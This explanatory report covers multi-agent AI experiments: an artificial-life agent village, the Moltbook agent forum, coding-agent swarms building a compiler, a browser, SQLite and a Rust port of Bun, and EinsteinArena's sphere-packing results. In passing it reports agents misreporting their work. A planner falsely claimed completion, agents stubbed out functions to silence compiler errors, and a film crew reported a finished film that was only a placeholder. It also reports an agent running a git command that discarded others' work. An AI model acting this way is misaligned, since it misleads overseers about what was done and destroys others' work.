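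In late April, however, the researchers had rewritten the prompt. The original, inherited from the software OpenLife is built on, described a personal assistant with no goals of its own, told it not to pursue self-preservation, and encouraged it to stay silent when nobody addressed it. The new one described "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues accept that the new prompt probably caused much of the change and that they can't separate its effect from emergence. Any increase in unprompted talking, for example, would mostly come from removing the instruction to stay silent.

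The measure also depends on how busy the channel is. Suppose an agent posts once an hour, whatever anyone else does. If others post every ten minutes, all its messages count as reactions. If they post only once an hour, at a time unrelated to the agent's, about three-quarters of its messages count as spontaneous. Activity fell once the allowance capped spending, so the high share of spontaneous messages in the later weeks may partly reflect a quieter channel.

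#### Differences between agents

To test whether the agents became distinct individuals, the researchers turned what each wrote into embeddings and calculated a silhouette score. For one text, let $a$ be its average distance from the same agent's other texts, and $b$ its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$, for example, the score would be 0.25. A score near 0 means that the agents' texts are mixed together, and a score of 1 means they are perfectly separated. For work the agents did without an incoming message, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above where it started. When the agents talked to one another, it stayed near zero, so they sounded alike.

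The score measures what the texts are about, and Masumori and colleagues say that it doesn't show a stable personality. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while liv made animations out of text characters, and such different activities would lead them to write about different subjects. The new prompt was also introduced partway through the rise, and agents no longer in the role of assistant may have shown more of their own model's habits. Comparing only sami and uro, which both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, would rule out that explanation, but the published score combines all the agents.

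#### Trust among strangers

After liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. They later built a system in which agents sign hashes of each other's memories to vouch that a peer is a continuing agent and not a human posing as one. A signed hash can show that a memory file hasn't changed since a peer signed it, but not that its contents are true, so a signed copy of the Village's memories would still have included the contact list.

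Humans opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and kept changing the software, often at the agents' request. The agents could learn that they were part of an artificial-life experiment, and some discussed it. This knowledge may have prompted some of their writing about survival. Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life or full autonomy. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety because they controlled the money and could stop any agent.

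## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, in late January 2026. Anyone could send in an agent, whereas the AI Village has a few dozen agents and a staff that watches them. Within days, Moltbook had more than a million registered accounts. Screenshots spread that seemed to show agents founding a religion and plotting against their owners. Researchers have since collected millions of posts from the site but still disagree about how much the agents did on their own and whether they influenced one another.

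### How agents join and post

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic forums called submolts, comment on other agents' posts and vote them up or down. Votes help determine how high a post appears in the feed, and they add up to its author's karma score. Humans may read the site but are not supposed to post. Schlicht had an AI assistant write all the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

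The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that owners connect to a language model of their choice.

1. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file and tells the agent to read another, which contains Moltbook's instructions.
2. The agent registers and receives an access key, along with a link that lets the owner claim the account.
3. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. At launch, the instructions set a minimum of four hours. The agent reads the feed, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again.
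4. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any moment, and can choose the subject or dictate the text.

The instructions also suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". An agent that posts about its owner may therefore be following the platform's prompt, even if its owner isn't directing it at the time.

Moltbook's community is much smaller than its number of accounts suggests. In early February the site reported 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to an early Russian report, Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once by 6 October.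 By then the site claimed 2.92 million registered agents, so only about 6% had ever posted or commented.

### A religion, manifestos and a currency

In Moltbook's first week, many observers thought the agents were building a society. Agents discussed their own consciousness, argued about governance, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to be planning a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

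The religion, Crustafarianism, was the most elaborate example. One owner said his agent invented it while he slept, wrote its doctrines, built a website and began to preach. Its principles included "memory is sacred" and "the heartbeat is a prayer". Its 64 prophets could add verses to its scripture. If the owner's account is accurate, an agent started the project unprompted and others added to it.

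Agents could also "mint" tokens, a currency of sorts, by posting a short machine-readable message in a format called mbc-20. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February, 96% of everything posted that day.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The crustacean theme was already in the names Moltbook and OpenClaw, and "heartbeat", "memory" and "context" are ordinary terms in agent software. A language model could easily turn them into a mock religion, whether or not its owner asked for one. A simple script can produce the token messages without a language model, so their number is little evidence of what agents chose to do. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Until the site fixed a security failure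 in its first week, outsiders could also post under any agent's name.

### Testing for autonomy with timestamps

The heartbeat is the basis of Li's test, which takes evenly spaced posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting. For each agent, Li took the times of its posts and ignored its comments, since a mention by another agent can trigger an immediate reply. He then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation:

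$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean gap}}$$

Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. The agents below are invented, and the last two show how the test can give the wrong result.

| Agent | Hours between posts | CoV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts whenever its timer wakes it | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 0.10 | Autonomous |
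| Posts when its owner tells it to | 1, 1, 1, 21, 1 | 1.60 | Human-influenced |
| Wakes every 4 hours but often has nothing to post | 4, 12, 4, 4, 16 | 0.63 | Undecided |
| Posts every 4 hours, interrupted by one site outage | 4 (twenty times), 44 | 1.44 | Human-influenced |

Moltbook went offline for nearly two days to fix the security failure. An earlier version of Li's study describes how he calculated the gaps but doesn't mention removing the outage from them. If he left it in, he would have counted some agents that never had human help as human-influenced.

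The test can also mistake human direction for autonomy. If an owner orders an agent to promote a token at every heartbeat, the timing of its posts will look autonomous. The autonomous group also appears to include accounts other than ordinary heartbeat agents. Its median member posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes at most every four hours has only six chances to post each day. To post that often at even intervals, the median member must have been running on a faster timer, perhaps one its owner had scripted.

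#### How much the test could classify

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in Li's data had the five posts the test required. Li classed 54.8% of these as human-influenced and 15.3% as autonomous, which is about 10% and 3% of all the agents, so the test doesn't show that humans were behind most of the site's activity.

The results also changed a lot between versions. The earlier version, which covered fewer days and required only three posts, classed 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, agents with irregular timing were slightly more likely to post promotional content and to belong to owners with no followers on X, but timing had no significant relationship with either in the later version.

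This left the outage as the main check on the method. Every agent needed a new access key afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, which he takes to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But he contradicts this elsewhere, when he attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to heartbeat agents returning before human operators.

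Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. He says it lasted 44 hours, but he places it between the afternoon of 31 January and the early afternoon of 3 February, which is about 68 hours. A 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February. That fits the daily counts in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which list 19,753 active agents on 2 February and have no entry for the day before. If the site did restart on 2 February, the agents Li counted as the first to return were posting a full day after the restart.

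#### Where the viral topics came from

Li also searched for the first post on each of six viral topics, checked its author's posting times, and compared how common the topic was before and after the outage.

| Topic | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
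| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The declines are poor evidence of human effort. "My human" declined more than Crustafarianism did, although Li attributes "my human" to the platform's instructions. A topic's share can also shrink because other posts, such as advertising, become more common.

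Who wrote the first post on a topic is weak evidence of who wrote the thousands that followed. Li found 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and language models readily write about it when told they are AIs on a forum for AIs. He considers the first of these posts too sophisticated for an agent because it linked quantum computing with neuroscience, but current models do this easily. His study gives good reason to doubt that autonomous agents started the viral topics, but it doesn't establish that humans wrote the posts. For most of them, the model's training data is at least as likely an explanation.

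### Attention without much conversation

Other researchers set aside who was behind each post and asked how the population behaved. Their datasets differ a great deal in length.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 27 January – 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | Timing of posts |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Launch – 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | Change in an agent's writing after votes and comments |
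| Feng and colleagues | 27 January – 28 February | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | Conventions, complaints and behaviour after a popular post |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Distribution of attention |

In the longest dataset, attention on Moltbook resembles attention on human forums. Most posts get few comments and a handful get thousands, a pattern known as a heavy-tailed distribution. For posts with at least 100 comments, the probability of reaching $n$ comments falls roughly as

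$$P(N \ge n) \propto n^{-1.22}$$

Each time the comment threshold doubles, the number of posts that reach it therefore falls by a factor of about 2.3. On Reddit the factor is between 1.6 and 1.9, so very large discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. New comments taper off at about the same rate as on human social media. These figures exclude 33,578 posts that spam accounts had flooded. Those posts held about half of all the comments collected.

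On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, but don't know the cause.

A heavy tail can arise without agents learning from one another. If a feed puts popular posts at the top and agents comment on what they see, popular posts will become more popular. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that used a public wiki to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copy whatever the page shows them reproduced most of the group's structure, including a heavy-tailed distribution of how many agents met on a page. So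 a population can look organised even if none of its members undergoes lasting change.

There was little back-and-forth on Moltbook. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Feng and colleagues found 2.9% over a longer period. Li's figure is probably too low, because he had only 11.6% of the site's comments and would have missed many replies, but even 2.9% is far below the human range. Discussions mostly grew wider rather than deeper, and in those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels.

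### Do votes and comments change what agents write?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* contains the most direct test of whether agents learn from feedback. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest. They turned the posts into embeddings and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. If $C$ is the average of the current ten posts, $N$ of the next ten, $T$ of the top three and $B$ of the bottom three, and $d$ is the distance between two averages, the score is

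$$\text{NP} = [d(N,B)-d(C,B)] - [d(N,T)-d(C,T)]$$

Suppose an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Its score is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, which suggests that it is adapting.

The real scores centred on zero and looked almost the same as the scores after the researchers shuffled the votes among the ten posts, which removes any link between votes and content. A similar test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the post the agent had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

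The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. After nearly two weeks, the agents seemed to have no shared idea of which users or posts mattered.

This is good evidence against a large average effect, but the tests have limits. They included only agents with at least 20 posts, and the most active agents changed their writing least. Many posts get hardly any votes, so the difference between an agent's three highest- and three lowest-voted posts may often be due to chance. An agent could also learn a useful fact from a comment without changing its usual subjects.

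#### Norms and complaints

Feng and colleagues concluded that agents develop norms, enforce them and respond to rewards. They grouped similar posts within each submolt and had a language model judge whether the posts in each group followed a clear convention. The model identified at least one convention in 130 of 189 submolts. However, they gave the model only the ten posts nearest the centre of each group, which are the most likely to resemble each other. Agents may also write alike because they run on similar models and read the same instructions, rather than because they learned a norm from each other.

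Their evidence on complaints is better. When token messages flooded the site, agents in submolts unconnected with trading wrote 886 posts about them, of which 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". The messages used mbc-20, a format native to Moltbook, so the agents were probably reacting to what they saw in the feed, even if they had learned how people complain about spam from their training data. Hostility also seemed to spread. Of the replies to hostile posts, 13.7% were hostile, compared with 3.6% of the replies to other posts, though some subjects may attract hostility in both posts and replies.

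#### Behaviour after a popular post

The evidence on rewards is the weakest. Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came later. The share was around 60% for agents with high karma, which the researchers interpret as the reward encouraging agents to post. But it was only about 35% for agents with little karma, which by the same reasoning would mean that the reward discouraged them. The timing of the most upvoted post could produce either result. If that post came during the launch, when the site was busiest, most of the agent's posts will come afterwards whether or not the votes affected it.

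Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their personality descriptions. The average similarity fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it. But in a separate analysis that didn't consider rewards, similarity declined steadily over agents' first week, so a comparison around almost any date might show a fall. They could have checked this by making the same comparison around a random post from each agent.

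*The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a shift towards upvoted patterns as a known behaviour of Moltbook agents. Feng and colleagues' results don't support this claim, because the researchers measured how far an agent's posts moved from its personality, not whether the posts moved towards what had earned votes.

#### Can both findings be right?

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An agent that reads a feed full of spam has the spam in its context window and may well complain about it. At its next heartbeat it starts again from its personality file and whatever it saved, so it may return to its usual subjects. Complaints and hostile replies are immediate responses, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested for changes that lasted over ten or twenty posts.

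The two studies conflict on rewards, and the negative result is more convincing because that study used a shuffled baseline. However, its data end on 8 February, a day before token posts peaked, so agents may have responded more to rewards later. Moltbook's owner could settle the question by adding votes to randomly chosen posts and comparing what those agents wrote next with what other agents wrote.

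### Moltbook under Meta

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, TechRadar reports. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. The site is still running but is much less active. De Marzo and colleagues report roughly 10,000 new posts a day in early October, with a few dozen newly active agents. About 124,000 agents had been active in the busiest week of the launch.

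To claim an account, an owner must now confirm an email address and post a code on X. By October, owners had claimed only 214,000 of the 2.92 million registered agents, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The site's documentation now recommends that agents visit every 30 minutes, so Li's test would need a new baseline.

A few accounts dominate what remains. The ten most active accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, compared with 6% during the viral phase. References to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% of sampled posts to 0.7%. Li had found the religion in only about 0.5% of posts before the outage, so Exame probably used a broader list of words or a sample that favoured popular posts.

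Agents now write more about engineering and security. The most upvoted posts in September covered problems such as tool calls that stay in a queue after an agent has lost permission to make them. Other agents could use advice like this if it is correct, but Moltbook has only votes to sort good advice from bad. In contrast, EinsteinArena, a forum for agents working on mathematics, ties posts to results that a program has checked.

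## Teams of coding agents in one repository

Agents that write code, unlike those exchanging advice on Moltbook, can run their work and see whether it succeeds. In 2026 several companies had dozens or even thousands of agents work on a single program. These teams built a C compiler, a web browser that partly works, and a new version of a tool with 22 million downloads a month. Each time, humans had prepared tests, instructions or a reference program, so it's unclear how much of the coordination came from the agents.

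### Locks, merges and collisions

The agents share a repository, a folder of code that also stores its earlier versions. Most teams manage it with a program called Git. In February 2026 Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described a simple way to divide the work:

1. An agent copies the latest version of the repository into its own isolated workspace.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. This file is the lock.
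3. It edits its private copy and runs the tests.
4. It downloads the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the lock.
5. The scaffold starts a new session with an empty context window, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose agents A and B both start from version 100 and choose if-statements. Each creates the lock file in its own copy. A uploads first, which makes version 101, and Git rejects B's upload because B's copy is out of date. When B downloads version 101, Git reports that both agents created the same file, so B switches to loops. (The two files need different contents, such as the agent's name. Git merges identical files without a warning, and both agents would then believe they held the lock.)

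Their changes can still clash later. While working on if-statements, A changes a shared function from `parse_block(tokens)` to `parse_block(tokens, scope)`. B's new loop code still calls `parse_block(tokens)`. Because A and B edited different lines, Git merges their changes without reporting a conflict, and the program no longer compiles. B finds out only by compiling and testing the merged version. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats such silent breakage as a central unsolved problem, because it can happen even when each agent's work is good on its own. Tests therefore help agents coordinate their work as well as check its quality.

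### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No agent managed the others, and they could communicate only through the repository. Each agent usually picked the most obvious next problem, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

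The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites Carlini tried.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Linux 6.9 for ARM and RISC-V processors | Built |
| Linux 6.9 for x86 processors | Built, with an existing compiler, GCC, handling the 16-bit start-up code |
| SQLite, PostgreSQL, Redis, FFmpeg, QEMU, Doom | Built |
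| Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiler output into a finished program | Still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's |
| Speed of the compiled programs | Slower than GCC's with all optimisations off |

The new compiler's output for the 16-bit code was over 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. The model clearly mattered, since the earlier Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could build any large real program.

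#### When every agent met the same bug

Dividing the work was easy at first because each agent could take a different failing test from among hundreds. Later, each took a different small open-source program. But building the Linux kernel is one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The extra agents contributed nothing.

Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. Suppose the kernel had eight files and the agents' compiler mishandled files 3 and 6. One agent uses that compiler for files 1 to 4 and GCC for the rest. The resulting kernel fails, so the agent switches files back to GCC until it identifies file 3 as the cause. Another agent starts with files 5 to 8 and finds file 6. The two agents can then fix different bugs at the same time.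 Some files failed only in combination, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The agents did the debugging, but a human devised the method and GCC supplied the known-good output. Carlini reports spending most of his effort on tests and feedback of this kind. For example, agents would often run tests for hours, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something. If 16 agents draw 10% samples independently, together they cover $1-0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$ of the tests, so the team can catch most errors even though each agent runs only a tenth of the tests.

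Carlini's project shows that 16 agents can share a repository without a manager. He doesn't report a run in which one agent had the same budget, so the project doesn't show that 16 agents produce a better compiler than one agent working for longer. The agents had no internet access, but their model had almost certainly been trained on the code of open-source compilers. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, was generally impressed by the result. Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes human judgement about design more important.

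### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used far more agents on a browser called FastRender. Its engineer Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that he also began with equal agents and locks. This time the approach failed, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The agents recorded their tasks in one shared file and had to lock it before changing it, but they held the lock too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it.

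For example, if a task takes an agent 20 minutes and it holds the lock for 10 of them, one agent finishes three tasks an hour, but any number of agents can finish at most six, because only one can hold the lock at a time. Carlini's agents locked one task each, so a slow agent didn't block the other 15. This difference may explain why locks worked for one team and not the other, although the teams also used different models.

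Lin then removed the lock and made writes fail if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, and the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

#### Planners and workers

Separate roles worked better, though Lin needed several attempts to find the right ones. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one version that fixed the plan in advance and had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single agent planned, supervised, merged and judged the work, and it began to stop at random and claim it had finished when it hadn't. An agent that checked every merge also became a bottleneck.

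In the final design, a root planner divides the project into tasks and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which divide them further. Planners write no code. A worker takes one task, completes it in a private copy of the repository without communicating with other workers, and sends its planner a report that includes any problems it found. Hard tasks get done because workers no longer choose their own tasks, and no agent has to wait for a shared file.

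Lin also stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to work perfectly. Under the strict rule, one typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's work, much as Carlini's agents had on the kernel. Without the rule, small errors appeared at a steady rate, and other agents soon fixed them. The system then ran for a week without intervention, with about 2,000 agents at its peak, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026).

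Lin changed models, prompts and roles during the project, so the account can't show how much the roles alone improved the results. Lin considers the prompts more important than the scaffold or the model. For instance, planners told to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, but they planned much more ambitiously when the prompt asked for 20 to 100.

#### How well it worked and how much was new

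Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Fortune, 2026). The first public version had failing checks and no build instructions, but Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found that a later version built and ran. In Lin's demonstration, the browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished engine.

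FastRender's code was poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. Buntz's *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (2026) quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the open-source browser engine Servo, calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti".

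Cursor also said the agents had built the browser from scratch, which overstates what they did. They took the code for some page layouts from the Taffy library, and Buntz lists Servo among the browser's other sources. Lin accepts that the agents should probably have written some of this themselves, and blames the instructions, which didn't limit outside code. A later run banned specific libraries. The size of the project is also uncertain. Lin puts it at over a million lines, while Buntz counted 3.16 million by including third-party code, test files and generated documentation.

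One programmer was annoyed by the publicity and built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust libraries, and displayed Willison's blog. Building a browser that can display a basic web page evidently doesn't take thousands of agents or a million lines of code. But a human steered this agent, and FastRender attempted much more, including a JavaScript engine.

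### A better test with SQLite

Cursor's next, more informative experiment compared the old system with a redesigned one on the same task, with the same models and time limit (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from 835 pages of documentation. Lin's team scored the result on a test suite that the agents didn't know existed, then checked the code for cheating. The two systems behaved very differently with the model Grok 4.5 in every role.

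| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | Roughly 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Code packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Tests passed | Paused before two hours | 80% after four hours, later 100% |

The three SQL packages are an example of what Lin calls split-brain design, in which planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. With two other sets of models, the old system eventually passed 97% and 100% of the tests, but needed four to six times as much code as the new one.

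Cursor had replaced Git with its own version-control system, which can handle about 1,000 commits a second, but the successful Grok run made only about 1,000 commits in two hours. The number of commits is a poor measure of progress, so the large numbers reported for the browser are less impressive.

The comparison is good evidence that the redesign helped, but Lin changed too many things at once to show which changes mattered. Both systems were swarms, so the comparison also can't show whether the task needed a swarm.

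### Moving Bun to another language

The best-documented project to reach ordinary users is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Jarred Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral source, but the new code is in daily use, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June.

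The first full attempt broke down after about two minutes. The agents were working in the same folder, and one ran a Git command that sets aside every uncommitted change, including other agents' unfinished work. Another restored the changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned such commands in the workflow. A separate copy of the folder for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the agents between four copies, with 16 in each.

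Much of the task list then came from compiler errors. The compiler reported about 16,000 of them after one reorganisation of the code, and the workflow sorted them by package and file so that agents could fix them in parallel without discussing who would do what. Some agents removed errors by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner dealt with this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Each change had two reviewers, which were agents with separate context windows that looked only for faults.

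Bun's existing test suite, which had more than a million checks, was written in TypeScript, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions. The rewrite passed the whole suite on every platform, but users still encountered at least 19 new bugs, all since fixed. In one, an assertion, which is a check for programming mistakes, contained a line that updated a list of files. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust removes that kind of assertion from release versions, so the list was updated only in the debug version.

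### Recovering from a crash

An agent that crashes can leave a lock behind, and other agents then have to work out whether it is still in use. The crashed agent's unfinished plans can also be lost. Google tested a remedy with Scion, its open-source software for running teams of agents, although these teams made short films instead of programs. *What 10 autonomous film crews taught us about agent teamwork* (Holmes and Chinoy, 2026) describes crews in which a writer, a technical lead and an editor exchanged messages and shared a folder.

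When one editor crashed during final assembly, the technical lead opened the editor's timeline plan and finished the film. The agent that coordinated the event restarted the producer of a documentary about the event several times, and each new instance continued from its predecessor's files. Crews that had kept their decisions only in messages lost them after a restart. It worked best to write decisions in a file and send the file's location in a message. Although Holmes and Chinoy don't count the crashes or recoveries, the explanation is convincing because a new agent can read a file but not a lost context window.

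However, a file's existence doesn't guarantee that the work was done. In a pilot, one crew reported that it had finished a film, but the file was a 94-byte placeholder. The later crews had checkpoints where at least one agent checked another's work.

### Where the coordination came from

Lin's team tried several structures and assigned the roles in the final browser team itself, so the structure was not emergent. Lin suggests that it was, because the agents resembled a human software team and nobody had trained the models to work that way.

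The agents did adjust to one another in smaller ways. One FastRender agent borrowed an existing JavaScript engine because it knew others were still writing theirs, and it planned to remove the borrowed one later. In a film crew of agents, the editor read a line in the writer's script and built eight seconds of silence around it without being asked. The agents also resolved most merge conflicts themselves. When Lin had the browser split into many packages, the code was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days.

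Humans made most of the decisions that affected the whole team, such as what to build, what counted as correct, and how to divide a task when all the agents were stuck on it. They could do this partly because all four software projects reproduced something that already existed. C compilers, browsers and SQLite have detailed documentation, and Bun had its own earlier code and tests. Without such a reference, a team would have to agree on what its program should do before it could test anything.

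Carlini's kernel problem would be a good test of how much agents can coordinate by themselves. Researchers could give 16 agents the same task with GCC installed but without his comparison method. If one agent invented something similar and the others adopted it, the team would have solved the coordination problem without his help.

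## EinsteinArena, an open forum where agents work on mathematics

Agents on EinsteinArena try to improve on the best answers found so far to open problems in mathematics, whereas the coding teams mostly rebuilt existing programs. Nobody knows the best possible answers, but a program can check and score any answer an agent proposes. Researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that sells computing power for AI, launched the site on 19 March 2026. Its best-known result is an arrangement of 604 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, up from the previous record of 593.

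### How the platform works

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built EinsteinArena and describe it in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*. Each problem on the site has a verifier, a leaderboard and a discussion board.

The verifier, which scores submissions, is a public Python program that agents can download to test candidates before submitting one. The problems come from earlier work on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs.

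The leaderboard shows each agent's best solution, and any agent can download it and continue from it. An agent has to beat the leader by a minimum margin to take first place, which prevents it from winning on a rounding difference. Agents post questions, partial results and failed approaches on the discussion board.

Anyone can enter an agent by giving it an instruction file called `skill.md`, which explains how to register and submit. To register, the agent must find a number $n$ that, when combined with a random value from the site and hashed, gives a result starting with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes about $2^k$ attempts. If $k$ were 20, that would be about a million, which is little computation for one agent but a lot for someone registering 100,000.

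James Zou, one of the builders, has described the puzzle as a way for participants to prove that they are AI agents, according to AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026). Solving it doesn't prove this, because a human can run a script that solves it. Participants also aren't asked who operates an agent or how much the operator helps it.

### The kissing number

The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions it is six, which Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates by arranging six pennies around another. Seen from the centre, neighbouring pennies are 60° apart, so six complete the circle. Seven evenly spaced pennies would be only 51.4° apart and would overlap.

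The same test works in any dimension. Suppose every sphere has radius 1, and let the unit vector $u$ point from the centre of the middle sphere towards the centre of an outer one, which is then at $2u$. Two outer spheres at $2u$ and $2v$ don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart:

$$\|2u-2v\|^2 = 8-8\langle u,v\rangle \ge 4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \langle u,v\rangle \le \tfrac12$$

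The inner product $\langle u,v\rangle$ of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 60° is one half. If every pair in a list of $N$ unit vectors has an inner product of at most one half, all the vectors are at least 60° apart, so at least $N$ spheres fit. A list of 594 vectors has 176,121 pairs.

A yes-or-no test wouldn't help an agent see how close it was, so EinsteinArena adds up the overlaps instead:

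$$C=\sum_{i<j}\max\left(0,\ 2-\text{distance between centres } i \text{ and } j\right)$$

With seven evenly spaced pennies, neighbouring centres are 1.736 apart, so the score is about $7\times 0.264 = 1.85$. A valid arrangement scores exactly 0.

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which is too few to confirm that the overlap is exactly zero. In a good arrangement, thousands of pairs touch exactly. Rounding can turn an inner product of 0.5 into 0.5000000000000001, which makes a valid solution fail. It can also hide an overlap of $10^{-20}$, because $2-10^{-20}$ rounds to 2. Even a tiny overlap disqualifies an arrangement. In dimension 12, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports 842 points, but their largest inner product is 0.5009, which is over the limit of 0.5, so the result doesn't beat the 841 already found.

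### From 593 to 604

For about 40 years, the best known arrangement in dimension 11 had 582 spheres. The mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised this to 592 in 2022, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds* reports that Ganzhinov still considered the bound weak in October 2025 and believed it could go well beyond 600. EinsteinArena's builders therefore chose a problem with room for improvement and initially asked for 594 spheres.

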